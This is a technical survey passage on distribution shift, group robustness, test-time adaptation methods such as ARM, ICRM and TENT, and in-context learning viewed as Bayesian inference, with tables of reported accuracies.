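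How conservative a method needs to be depends on what is known about the errors. Annotating a small random sample can rule out many of the worst cases, as in the example where the limit fell from 38% to 22%. Without one, the choice of $\gamma$ is largely a guess. A small value may not cover the true group, and a large one may make the constraints impossible to meet.

### Choosing a model with annotated groups

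The same uncertainty affects evaluation. If an inferred group is the right size but 28% of its members are intruders, 90% accuracy on it is compatible with anything from 62% to 100% on the true group. If the same procedure infers the groups for both training and validation, it may also miss the rare groups in both datasets. This could happen when the procedure clusters a network's features and those features do not represent the background. The validation score could then improve while the model continues to fail on waterbirds on land.

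Many methods avoid this by using true group labels in the validation data, though not in training. Wang, Li and colleagues sort methods by how they use these labels. The table gives the average of their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

| Method | Group labels in training | Use of group labels in validation | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | None | 59.1% |
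| XRM with group DRO | No | None | 83.1% |
| EIIL | No | Choosing the model | 76.3% |
| JTT | No | Choosing the model | 79.0% |
| CnC | No | Choosing the model | 82.1% |
| DFR | No | Fitting the last layer and choosing the model | 83.8% |
| ProME | No | Fitting the last layer and choosing the model | 87.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Choosing the model | 83.4% |

All the scores except ProME's come from earlier papers with different procedures, so small differences mean little. XRM uses no group labels but comes within a point of group DRO, which shows that a method can do well on these benchmarks without group labels in the validation data. But JTT did much worse on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues chose its settings without those labels.

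ProME uses the annotated validation data even more heavily than JTT. It saves several versions of the network during training and fits a new last layer for each, giving every true group in the validation data equal weight. The paper calls this step *repair*. ProME then keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy after repair. Judging a network after repair makes sense because its features may be good even if its original last layer relies on the background. On CelebA, repairing a single saved network gave 86.9%, while choosing among several repaired networks gave 89.3% or 89.9%, depending on which ones were saved. But ProME ranks the networks on the same validation examples it used to fit their last layers, so the scores it ranks them by are probably too high.

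Repair also hides most of the difference between good and bad inferred groups. On Waterbirds, Wang, Li and colleagues changed one part of ProME's training at a time and measured worst-group accuracy before and after repair.

| Version of the training method | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| ProME's inferred environments | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Environments based on each example's loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
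| Environments taken from a separate, fixed network | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |

Without the penalty, the environments barely affect training, because the method only averages the losses of two halves of the data. Yet after repair, this version is as accurate as the others. The spread in accuracy between versions shrinks from 12.2 points before repair to 1.3 points after, which is within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, it shrinks from 10.0 to 0.3 points.

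ProME's high final accuracy is weak evidence that it infers good groups, because much of the gain on Waterbirds comes from the annotated validation images. Fitting the last layer to group-balanced training data gives 73.8% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for validation data. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the training set having only 56 images of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the gap is 1.8 points.

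### Choosing a model without annotated groups

Garg and colleagues evaluate their neural classification trees with a criterion that needs only class labels. After the first split, a two-class tree has an easy and a hard leaf for each class. The criterion sorts the validation examples by the leaf the tree predicts for them and takes the lowest accuracy in any leaf. Garg and colleagues use this value to decide which settings to use, when to stop training, and whether to split the tree again. They keep a deeper tree unless its score falls below the best so far by more than a margin for sampling error.

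They then checked the criterion against the true groups. The rank correlation in the table measures how well the criterion orders stages of training by their true worst-group accuracy, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The other columns give average scores for trees split once.

| Dataset | Rank correlation | Criterion, validation data | True worst-group accuracy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1% | 87.8% |
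| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| Colored MNIST, five classes | 0.90 | 79.2% | 72.3% |
| UMNIST | 0.43 | 78.1% | 94.4% |

The criterion ranks models much better than it estimates their accuracy. Its estimates are about 16 points too low on CelebA and UMNIST and 7 points too high on Colored MNIST, although differences between the validation and test data may explain part of these gaps. On ISIC, where the score is the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy, the rank correlation is 0.71. The rank correlation is lowest on UMNIST, where the first model classifies many of the rare 8s correctly. Most 8s still reach the hard leaf, but some go to the easy one, so the hard leaf matches the rare group less closely.

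The correlations compare stages of training within a run. Garg and colleagues also used the criterion for a more demanding task, comparing 50 to 100 combinations of settings for each dataset. With so many combinations, the one selected may be one whose inferred groups happen to give it a good score, even if the correlation within a run is high.

The way the criterion forms its groups can also hide a failure. Worst-group accuracy is based on the fraction of each true group that the model classifies correctly, while the criterion uses the fraction of examples in each leaf of the tree that belong to that leaf's class. Suppose there are 100 waterbirds on land, and the tree sends 40 of them to a landbird leaf with 1,000 landbirds and the other 60 to a leaf that contains only waterbirds. The two leaves have accuracies of 96% and 100%, but the accuracy on waterbirds on land is 60%. Separating the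 examples by true class before clustering, as GEORGE does, would keep the 40 mistakes among the waterbirds, though a cluster could still mix them with birds that the model classifies correctly.

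## Inferring the context at test time from unlabeled inputs

Training with groups, whether annotated or inferred, usually produces one fixed model that treats each new input separately. But inputs often arrive with others from the same context, such as a page of one person's handwriting. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund et al., 2020) shows a handwritten character that could be a "2" or an "a", depending on the writer. The paper's model reads it as a "2" when given two unlabeled characters from that writer, but correctly reads it as an "a" when given 50, which include examples of both. A model that sees only the one character can't tell which it is, even if it was trained with invariant learning or group DRO.

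A variant of Colored MNIST shows the benefit and risk of using the context instead of discarding the features that depend on it. Suppose color agrees with the label in 90% of images in context A and 10% in context B, while shape agrees in 75% in both. If the two contexts are equally common in training, color doesn't predict the label in the pooled data, so ERM and invariant learning both rely on shape and reach 75% accuracy in each context. A model given the context could predict the label from color in A, reverse that prediction in B, and reach 90% in both.

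As in the earlier Colored MNIST example, the color matches the digit's preliminary label in 70% of images in A and 30% in B, so unlabeled images can reveal the context. The table describes a model that infers the more likely context from earlier images and then treats it as certain.

| Earlier images | Probability of inferring the right context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
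| 50 | Over 99% | 90% |

With one earlier image, this does worse than following shape. A model that weighted both contexts by their posterior probabilities would still follow shape then and score 75%. In a third context, where color agrees with the label half the time, more images do not help, because both color rules score 50% while shape still scores 75%. Discarding color is therefore safer in new contexts, although using the context is better in ones like those in training.

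### When unlabeled inputs help

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, give the example of diagnosing diseases from magnetic resonance images, where the right reading depends on the brand of scanner. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the disease, $E$ the brand and $S$ a set of other images from the same scanner. The other images help if $I(Y;S\mid X)>0$, meaning that they reduce the uncertainty about the disease when the image itself is already known. This requires two things:

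- The environment carries information about the label beyond the input, $I(Y;E\mid X)>0$.
- The other inputs carry information about the environment beyond the input, $I(E;S\mid X)>0$.

Both are necessary because the other images are independent draws from the same environment. Once we know $X$ and $E$, they have nothing to add about $Y$, so

$$I(Y;S\mid X)\le\min\{I(Y;E\mid X),\ I(E;S\mid X)\}.$$

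The two conditions together do not always make unlabeled inputs useful. Suppose each hospital has its own camera and its own annotator. The images may reveal which camera was used, while the labels depend on the annotator. If the choices of camera and annotator are unrelated, both conditions hold, but the images do not help. If the other inputs fully determine the environment, the first condition is sufficient.

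When the training environments are recorded, we can test both conditions by training extra models. The first test compares a label predictor that receives the environment with one that doesn't. The second compares a model that predicts the environment from one input with one that predicts it from a set of inputs. Müller and colleagues found cases where each condition fails. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single image almost always reveals its style, so further images add nothing. In OfficeHome, which contains everyday objects in several image styles, a set of images identifies the environment better than one image does, but even the true environment label did not improve the predictions.

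The first condition also rules out *covariate shift*, where the inputs change between environments but the relation between input and label does not. Fog is roughly such a case, since a foggy photograph of a dog still shows a dog. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from knowing about the fog, but a real network may handle foggy images badly and benefit from an adjustment. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a limited model can benefit from context even when the true relation offers no benefit. Gains on corrupted photographs may therefore come from repairing a weakness in the network, so they are not clear evidence that the context carries any information about the label.

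### A summary of the batch

Adaptive risk minimization (ARM) trains a model to use unlabeled batches. In the version closest to the scanner example, it has a context network $\phi$ and a prediction network $g$, and each training step works as follows:

1. Choose one environment at random and draw $K$ labeled examples from it.
2. Turn each input into a vector and average the vectors, $c=\frac1K\sum_k\phi(x_k)$.
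3. Predict each label as $g(x_k,c)$, and update both networks to lower the loss.

The summary $c$ does not depend on the labels, so the model can compute it the same way at test time. A second version, ARM-BN, uses *batch normalization*, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. ARM-BN computes these statistics from the current batch, so they act as the summary.

Zhang and colleagues tested ARM on four datasets. FEMNIST contains digits and letters from individual writers, and the 35 test writers do not appear in training. Rotated MNIST has 14 angles, some rare in training. CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C contain photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur, and most of the test corruptions are types not seen in training. The table gives accuracy for the worst writer, angle or corruption.

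| Method | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| ERM, batch statistics at test time | 75.1% | 66.9% | 62.5% | 23.9% |
| Averaged summary, trained on mixed batches | 78.2% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 19.6% |
| ARM, averaged summary | 88.7% | 67.8% | 67.7% | 21.4% |
| ARM-BN | 82.8% | 72.6% | 71.1% | 27.7% |

The third row uses the same network as the fourth, but its training batches mix the environments. Most of the gain disappears, presumably because training on mixed batches doesn't push the network to learn what distinguishes one writer from another. Group DRO scored 58.1% on FEMNIST, below ERM. It had optimized for the worst-performing writers in the training set, and the test set contained different writers.

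An average can also lose information. Gupta and colleagues give the example of counting how many earlier inputs are larger than the current one. The count can be right in every case only if the averaged summary contains at least as many numbers as there are earlier inputs.

### Attention to earlier inputs

In-context risk minimization (ICRM), the method of Gupta and colleagues, keeps the earlier inputs separate. A transformer predicts each label from the current input and all earlier ones, and can give more weight to relevant earlier inputs. Unlike most in-context learning in language models, ICRM receives no labels for the earlier inputs. In training, each sequence comes from one environment, and the loss covers every position, including the first, where the context $C$ is empty.

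With an empty context, the best predictor of this kind is $P(Y\mid X)$ over the pooled training data, which is the same as for ERM. With long contexts from a training environment, its loss approaches that of a predictor that knows the environment:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}H(Y\mid X,C_t)=H(Y\mid X,E).$$

This result assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one environment, and that some function of the current input and the context converges to whatever in the environment matters for that input. If $I(Y;E\mid X)>0$, the limiting loss is strictly lower than ERM's. In the limit, no predictor that sees only the current input can have a lower expected loss than the predictor that also uses the context in any training environment, including the worst one.

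A single earlier input can be enough to improve predictions. Gupta and colleagues prove that every further input improves them more if the inputs depend on the environment and the label depends directly on both the input and the environment. This result concerns the average loss over environments, so a short, unrepresentative context can still make predictions worse in a particular environment.

New environments require stronger assumptions. Suppose the two classes form two bell-shaped clusters whose positions, spreads and sizes vary between environments. Unlabeled inputs reveal the clusters but not which class each one represents, an ambiguity that also arises in mixture models. The training environments can resolve this ambiguity if the new environment is more similar to one of them than to any of them with the classes swapped. Gupta and colleagues prove that an optimal in-context predictor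 exists under this condition, but they do not prove that training a transformer will find it.

They also argue that adding context can make a relation stable when removing features would not. Suppose a patient's outcome depends on the patient's own reading $x_1$ and on the hospital's average of another reading, $x_2$. Without that average as an input, ERM uses the patient's $x_2$ as a rough substitute, which can also distort the coefficient of $x_1$. With the average as an input, the same formula holds at every hospital.

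### Updates that lower prediction entropy

ARM and ICRM have to be part of training. TENT, introduced by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapts a network that is already trained, without the training data. For each batch it replaces the stored normalization statistics with those of the batch. It then takes a gradient step to lower the average entropy of the predictions,

$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_c \hat y_c\log\hat y_c,$$

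where $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Entropy is zero when a prediction is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The step changes only a scale and a shift for each normalized feature, less than 1% of the network's parameters. By default, it affects the next batch, because the network has already made its predictions for the current one.

TENT relies on confident predictions being correct more often than uncertain ones. With two classes, let $z$ be the log-odds of the first class and $p$ its probability. The entropy $H$ then satisfies $dH/dz=-z\,p(1-p)$, so lowering it pushes $z$ away from zero. On a single input, this only strengthens the current prediction, whether or not it is correct. TENT can correct a prediction because the inputs in a batch share parameters, so an update driven by confident inputs may move an uncertain one to the correct class.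 But the entropy is also zero if the network assigns every input to the same class with full confidence.

On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the unadapted network's average error was 40.8%. New normalization statistics reduced it to 17.3%, and adding entropy minimization (TENT) reduced it to 14.3%, so most of the improvement came from the statistics. On ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with TENT. But when a network trained on MNIST was tested on house numbers in photographs, TENT increased the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. This is consistent with TENT's reliance on the network's initial predictions, most of which were wrong.

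### The comparison of 2023

Gupta and colleagues compared all three approaches in 2023. The table shows accuracy for the worst FEMNIST test writer, given different numbers of unlabeled characters from that writer.

| Method | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| ARM | 23.6% | 59.5% | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| TENT | 55.2% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| ICRM | 59.8% | 69.3% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
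| ICRM, trained without environment labels | 57.5% | 62.7% | 65.0% | 62.9% |

ICRM starts close to ERM, as the theory predicts, and gets most of its gain from the first 25 characters. ARM's training never includes an empty context, which probably explains its 23.6% with no context. With 100 characters, ARM is no better than ERM here. It led ERM by about 5 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so its advantage depends on the setup.

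ICRM needs training data that records which characters share a writer, though not who the writers are. The last row shows the results when training sequences mix all the writers but each test context still comes from one writer. With 100 characters, accuracy falls from 70.6% to 62.9%, which leaves about a third of ICRM's lead over ERM. On Rotated MNIST, worst-case accuracy falls from 88.8% to 76.6%, below ERM's 80.8%.

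Not all of ICRM's gains come from inferring the context. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from a new hospital, ICRM scored 92.0% with no context and 90.8% with 100 images, compared with 68.6% for ERM. Mixing the hospitals in training made no difference. On Tiny ImageNet-C, ICRM's worst-case accuracy was 18.8% with no context and 19.4% with 100 images, compared with 9.5% for ERM. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features. The empty-context theorem predicts that ICRM with no context will have the same accuracy as ERM, so it does not describe these results.

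TENT lowered average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C from 31.7% without adaptation to 1.6% with batches of 25 images and 2.1% with batches of 100. Guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. The researchers reset the network after every batch, so errors could not build up over a long stream. They took ten entropy steps per batch instead of TENT's usual one, and a batch of at most 100 images leaves out at least half of the classes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, replacing the normalization statistics alone improved accuracy, which suggests that the entropy steps caused the collapse. On Camelyon17, which has only two classes, TENT raised accuracy from 67.9% to 89.4%.

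### Recognizing a new environment

The results for training environments do not apply if the new environment is too different. Müller and colleagues therefore also measure the distance from the batch summary to the nearest summaries in the training data, and flag the environment as new if the distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at a percentile of the distances in validation data from known environments. At the 95th percentile, for example, about 5% of familiar batches would raise a false alarm.

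The flag can select between two models. On Colored MNIST, Müller and colleagues switch from an ordinary model to an invariant one when they detect the test environment, where the colors are mostly reversed.

| Method | Training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Invariant model | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on a set of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
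| Switching, based on one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Switching between the ordinary and invariant models based on a set of images keeps nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy in the familiar environments and matches the invariant model's accuracy in the new one. A single image is not enough to identify the environment, because its colors and shapes also occur in training and only their proportions have changed. The method assumes that an invariant model is available, and without environment labels, obtaining one is the harder problem.

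Sometimes there is no better model to switch to. Müller and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals from weather data after training on every season except winter. The context-aware model's squared error was 2.09 in the familiar seasons and 5.7 in winter, only slightly lower than an ordinary model's 2.21 and 6.08. The set-based score separated winter from the other seasons perfectly, so a system could at least decline to predict in winter.

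Such a detector responds only to changes in the inputs, so it would miss a change that affects only the labels, such as annotators becoming less careful.

### Small, mixed, ordered and altered batches

A small batch gives a noisy summary. The mean of $n$ independent values has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is half a standard deviation for 4 inputs and a tenth for 100. With only one input and one value per feature, the mean equals that value, so normalization turns every input into zeros. A model can avoid the problem by adding inputs to its summary as they arrive. Zhang and colleagues found that ARM came close to its full accuracy within 10 inputs on Rotated MNIST and 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C.

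Mixed batches are the more serious problem for worst-case performance. In the example with contexts A and B, suppose a batch has 90 images from A and 10 from B. The color matches the digit in about 66% of them, so the model infers context A and follows color for every image. Its accuracy is 90% on the images from A and 10% on those from B, or 82% on average. Following shape would have given 75% on both. Adaptation therefore raises average accuracy by 7 points but lowers worst-context accuracy by 65 points. This is more likely to happen to a rare context, because its inputs are often a minority in the batch.

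The order of the inputs can mislead the model even if they all come from one context. Suppose a feature is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. In a balanced batch, normalization leaves it unchanged. If a flock of waterbirds passes the camera and makes up 80% of the batch, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.8, so the feature becomes 0.5 for waterbirds and −2 for landbirds. The evidence for each waterbird has halved because the batch contains more waterbirds. If the batch contains only waterbirds, the feature becomes zero. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues shuffled the test data, so their results do not show how TENT handles inputs that arrive in this kind of order.

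When predictions depend on other inputs in the batch, someone who controls some of those inputs can change the predictions for the rest. Suppose a batch contains 100 images from context A, and 70 of them have matching colors. An attacker who adds 41 images with mismatched colors makes context B the more likely one, and accuracy on the original images falls from 90% to 10% without any change to those images or the model. A batch summary that averages unbounded vectors is even easier to manipulate, since one extreme vector can move the average any distance. A model that processes each input separately is not vulnerable to this kind of attack.

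### Recent evaluations of test-time adaptation

Average accuracy can hide the conditions in which adaptation does harm. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) therefore reports results for each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. It compares an unadapted network with three methods: new normalization statistics alone, TENT, and EATA, a variant of TENT that updates only on selected inputs. Average accuracy rose by 12.2 points with new statistics, 13.3 with TENT, and 12.3 with EATA, but each method did worse than the unadapted network in six or seven of the 75 conditions.

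Adaptation lowered accuracy only under mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. At the highest severity, TENT raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. The failures therefore probably do not determine the worst-case accuracy across conditions, though they matter to someone whose images are only slightly foggy. Each batch contained 200 images with the same corruption, so the main experiment does not test mixed batches.

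Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran TENT and EATA through 256 batches without resetting them, switching to a new corruption every 32 batches, and found no collapse. In a separate test with batches of 32, 128 and 512 images, the other two methods improved steadily as the batches grew, but TENT did not.

EATA's accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to its filter for reliable inputs, but the threshold they set for a second filter may explain it better. That filter discards any input whose predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the average of earlier predictions. If that average is spread evenly over the ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32, so the second filter removes confident predictions while the first removes uncertain ones. This leaves almost nothing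 to learn from, so the result may not apply to filtering in general.

Selecting inputs with confident predictions does not guarantee that those predictions are correct. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network was right on only about 60–70% of the inputs that DeYO, a recent selective method, used for its updates. Updates on the rest strengthened wrong predictions. If a network relies on backgrounds, these could include confident mistakes on waterbirds on land, so adaptation could lower accuracy on the worst group.

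DualTTA, an alternative from Nguyen and colleagues, checks how each prediction responds to two changes. Shuffling patches of the image destroys the object's shape but keeps the textures, while changing the style of the features keeps the shape. If the prediction survives the shuffling but not the change of style, DualTTA treats it as probably wrong and raises its entropy. If the reverse is true, it lowers the entropy. This could catch a network that recognizes water instead of birds, but it assumes that shape is the stable feature. Where texture or color determines the label, the test could penalize correct predictions.

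### Falling back to the unadapted model

The simplest protection is to reset the network after every batch, as Gupta and colleagues did with TENT. This stops errors from accumulating, but it also discards useful adaptation and cannot prevent a collapse within one batch. CoTTA instead restores only a random selection of parameters to their original values at each step, and SAR restores the model only when its loss on a batch collapses.

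A warning could also trigger the return to the unadapted model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a statistical test that runs alongside adaptation and needs no test labels. The test uses the model's uncertainty to compute a lower bound on the adapted model's risk on the new data, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the risk on the source data. An alarm means that performance is worse than it was originally, but not necessarily that the unadapted model would do better, since that model may be failing on the same inputs.

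*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) addresses part of this problem by keeping the adapted model close to the original one, but relaxing this constraint as the original model's predictions become more uncertain. When those predictions are close to uniform, the original model has almost no influence. The guarantee does not cover an original model that is confident and wrong, which is a realistic case. In Müller and colleagues' experiment on Colored MNIST with reversed colors, the ordinary model scored 10.2%, so returning to it would have restored the failure. Falling back to a model that ignores color worked in that experiment.

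## Inferring the latent task within a sequence model

In ordinary *in-context learning*, unlike in ICRM, a transformer receives earlier inputs with their labels and must infer how they are related without any change to its parameters. For example, a prompt might pair several academic subfields with their fields and end with a subfield alone. The latent context is the task, which is the rule that links inputs to labels. This rule is the same for all the examples in a prompt but is not stated there.

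Suppose each training prompt comes from one task $c$, and task $c$ occurs with probability $P(c)$. Given labeled examples $D$ and a new input $x$, the ideal predictor averages over the tasks, weighted by their posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_c P(c\mid D)\,p(y\mid x,c).$$

No other predictor has a lower expected log loss over prompts drawn this way. For squared error, the best prediction is the mean of this distribution.

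### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose that in half of the training prompts, the label agrees with a digit's shape 80% of the time and color is irrelevant. In the other half, the label agrees with color 80% of the time and shape is irrelevant. Shape and color are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows one prompt as it gets longer. The query, the image to be classified, has shape 1 and color 0, so its more likely label is 1 if the task depends on shape and 0 if it depends on color.

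| Examples so far | Shape of latest | Color of latest | Label of latest | Probability of the shape task | Probability that the query's label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 68% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 94% | 76% |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 98% | 79% |

The first example doesn't change the odds of the shape task, because both tasks fit it equally well. Each later example multiplies or divides those odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After the second example, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. With more examples, the prediction approaches 80%, the limit set by the noise in the labels.

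The ideal predictor minimizes the average loss over training prompts, so it can perform poorly on a rare task. If only 1% of the training prompts used the color task, the odds against it would start at 99 to 1. Examples favoring color would have to outnumber those favoring shape by four before color had the higher posterior probability. In a prompt from the color task, reaching that margin takes about 13 examples on average. In a shorter prompt, the predictor usually follows shape.

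### How closely transformers match the ideal predictor

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the expected squared error of any in-context predictor $M$ into two parts. If $f(x)$ is the true value and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ the ideal prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-M)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)\big].$$

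The cross term is zero because $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the mean of $f(x)$ given the prompt. The first term, the *Bayes gap*, depends on the model and its training. The second, the *posterior variance*, is the same for every model, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it.

They also bound the posterior variance when the tasks come from $T$ families, such as linear and nonlinear functions. The bound is the lowest worst-case error possible within the true family, plus a term for not knowing the family that is proportional to

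$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-D_{\min}k/2}+(T-1)\,e^{-Ck}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples, $\alpha$ is the true family's share of the training prompts, and $D_{\min}$ and $C$ describe how quickly the examples rule out the other families. The factor $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is the starting odds against the true family, which are 99 in the example above. A rare family therefore starts at a disadvantage, which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

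For their main experiment, Wakayama and Suzuki chose two families for which they could compute the ideal prediction exactly. In one, the output was a weighted sum of five inputs plus a little noise. The other was the same, except that the inputs first went through a nonlinear function (tanh). They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on 12.8 million prompts with up to 15 examples each. Its error closely followed the ideal predictor's, and after three or four examples it was also close to the error of a predictor told the correct family. But the families were easy to tell apart. Their weights centered on 3 and −3 with a standard deviation of 1, so the same inputs tended to give outputs of opposite sign.

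With less training, the Bayes gap fell as the researchers used more or longer training prompts. A formula based mainly on the number of prompts multiplied by their length explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas using only one of these factors explained 3% or less.

A harder test used three families and more noise. The table shows the average squared errors.

| Noise level | Examples in the prompt | Posterior probability of the wrong families | Transformer | Ideal predictor | Predictor told the family |
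|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.814 | 1.738 | 1.136 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9.3% | 3.291 | 2.908 | 2.364 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

More noise makes the family slower to identify and the weights harder to estimate. After three examples, the transformer's error is 4% to 13% above the ideal predictor's. After five examples at the low noise level, it is 43% above, although both errors are small by then. In that case, the ideal predictor's error is about eight times that of the predictor told the family, even though the wrong families have only 0.1% of the posterior probability. A few prompts for which the wrong family is most probable could explain this, since their errors would be very large.

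Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) provide evidence from classification in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*. Each prompt contains labeled points from two bell-shaped clusters, and the model must assign a new point to one of them. The best rule depends on the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the point is under each cluster. In one set of prompts, the clusters have different centers, and the pair shifts position from prompt to prompt. In the other set, the clusters share a center but differ in spread, so the rule depends on the point's distance from the center.

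A two-layer transformer was correct 83.0% of the time when the clusters differed in spread, compared with 84.0% for an oracle that knew their true parameters. When the clusters differed in center, the transformer scored 78.3% and the oracle 84.6%. This 6.3-point gap overstates the transformer's shortfall, because the prompt only partly reveals the parameters and even an ideal in-context predictor would score below the oracle. But when the clusters shifted much further than in training, the correlation between the transformer's output and the log-likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57, so the model had learned an approximation that works best within its training range.

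### Recovering the task without using it well

A transformer can predict well without representing the task. Attention can compare the new input with each example and average the labels of the most similar ones. This shortcut fails when the new input is far from every example, whereas anyone who knows a linear rule's coefficients can apply it to any input. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) tested whether forcing a transformer to represent the task would make it more robust.

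They compared an ordinary transformer, which they call the *implicit* model, with an *explicit* model made of two networks:

1. A context network reads the labeled examples and summarizes them in a vector of fixed size, much smaller than the examples themselves.
2. A prediction network receives this vector and the new input, but never the examples.

The vector is a bottleneck that prevents direct comparison between the new input and the examples. The researchers trained both models from scratch to predict labels and matched their parameter counts. They expected the explicit model to do better when a few numbers describe the task, as in linear regression, and the implicit model to do better on functions drawn from a Gaussian process. No finite vector describes the whole of such a function, and the best prediction requires comparing the new input with every example.

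| Type of problem | Latent task | Change at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (linear, sinusoidal, neural network and others) | Coefficients, amplitudes or network weights | New inputs spread three times as widely |
| Classification (linear, neural network) | Weights of the decision rule | New inputs spread three times as widely |
| Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion puzzle | Rule governing a sequence of images | New combinations of known parts |
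| Alchemy, a game with stones and potions | Causal graph of how potions change stones | New combinations of known parts |
| Gene targeting, based on real cell data | Set of genes disabled in an experiment | New combinations of known parts |

Without a change at test time, all the models did well, and the implicit one was usually slightly ahead. With the change, every model did much worse on regression, though the implicit model's performance fell slightly less than the explicit model's. On classification and the three reasoning problems, all the models still did fairly well, with similar scores. The bottleneck therefore brought no general benefit, but regression was the only task where scores were low enough to leave much room for improvement.

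The vector may not have contained the right task, or the prediction network may not have used it correctly. Mittal and colleagues first trained a linear readout to recover the true latent task from the vector, without letting this training affect the model. The readout was accurate for most problems, and much more accurate than the same kind of readout applied to the raw examples. The exceptions were nonlinear regression and some classification problems, where the examples left the latent task uncertain. Adding a loss that trained the model to encode the true task also made almost no difference, apart from small gains on Raven's matrices.

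A readout can recover information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore changed the vector to encode a different task, and the explicit model's predictions changed to fit that task. They searched the implicit model for activations they could change in the same way but found none that worked.

Finally, they replaced the prediction network with the true function. For linear regression, this meant converting the vector into estimated coefficients and multiplying them by the new inputs. The replacement substantially improved performance under the shift and effectively solved most of the problems tested. The context network had inferred the right task, but the learned prediction network could not apply it to unfamiliar inputs.

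Multiplication shows how this can happen. Suppose the true rule is $y=2x$ and nearly all training inputs lie between −3 and 3. A prediction network could learn to multiply accurately in that range but hold its output constant beyond it. At $x=9$, it would predict 6 instead of 18, even if the inferred coefficient were correct. Wakayama and Suzuki reach a compatible theoretical conclusion that when only the inputs shift, the penalty for training on different inputs appears only in the Bayes gap.

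Nonlinear regression was an exception, because even the explicit model with the true function did poorly. The latent task there consists of all the weights of a neural network, which Mittal and colleagues suspect are too difficult to infer from the examples. A model that compares inputs directly does not need to infer them. Making the models larger did not change the result on linear regression, where the implicit model reliably beat the explicit one unless the latter had the true function.

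### A change of task within a prompt

The ideal predictor above assumes that every example in a prompt comes from the same task, so old examples count as much as new ones. Suppose a prompt starts with ten informative examples that favor color, then switches to the shape task. The predictor needs 11 examples favoring shape before it rates the shape task as more likely. A predictor that allowed for a 5% chance of a switch before each example would rate the shape task as slightly more likely after only two.

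*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of interference in small transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions of two variables. No training prompt switched between the two types. At test time, prompts had up to 20 examples of one type followed by up to 20 of the other, and the model had to make a prediction for the second type. Whether the switch was from linear to quadratic or the reverse, error rose with the number of examples before it and fell with the number after it. Each additional example after the switch reduced error by less than the previous one. When the prompt contained no linear examples, three or more quadratic examples brought the error close to zero.

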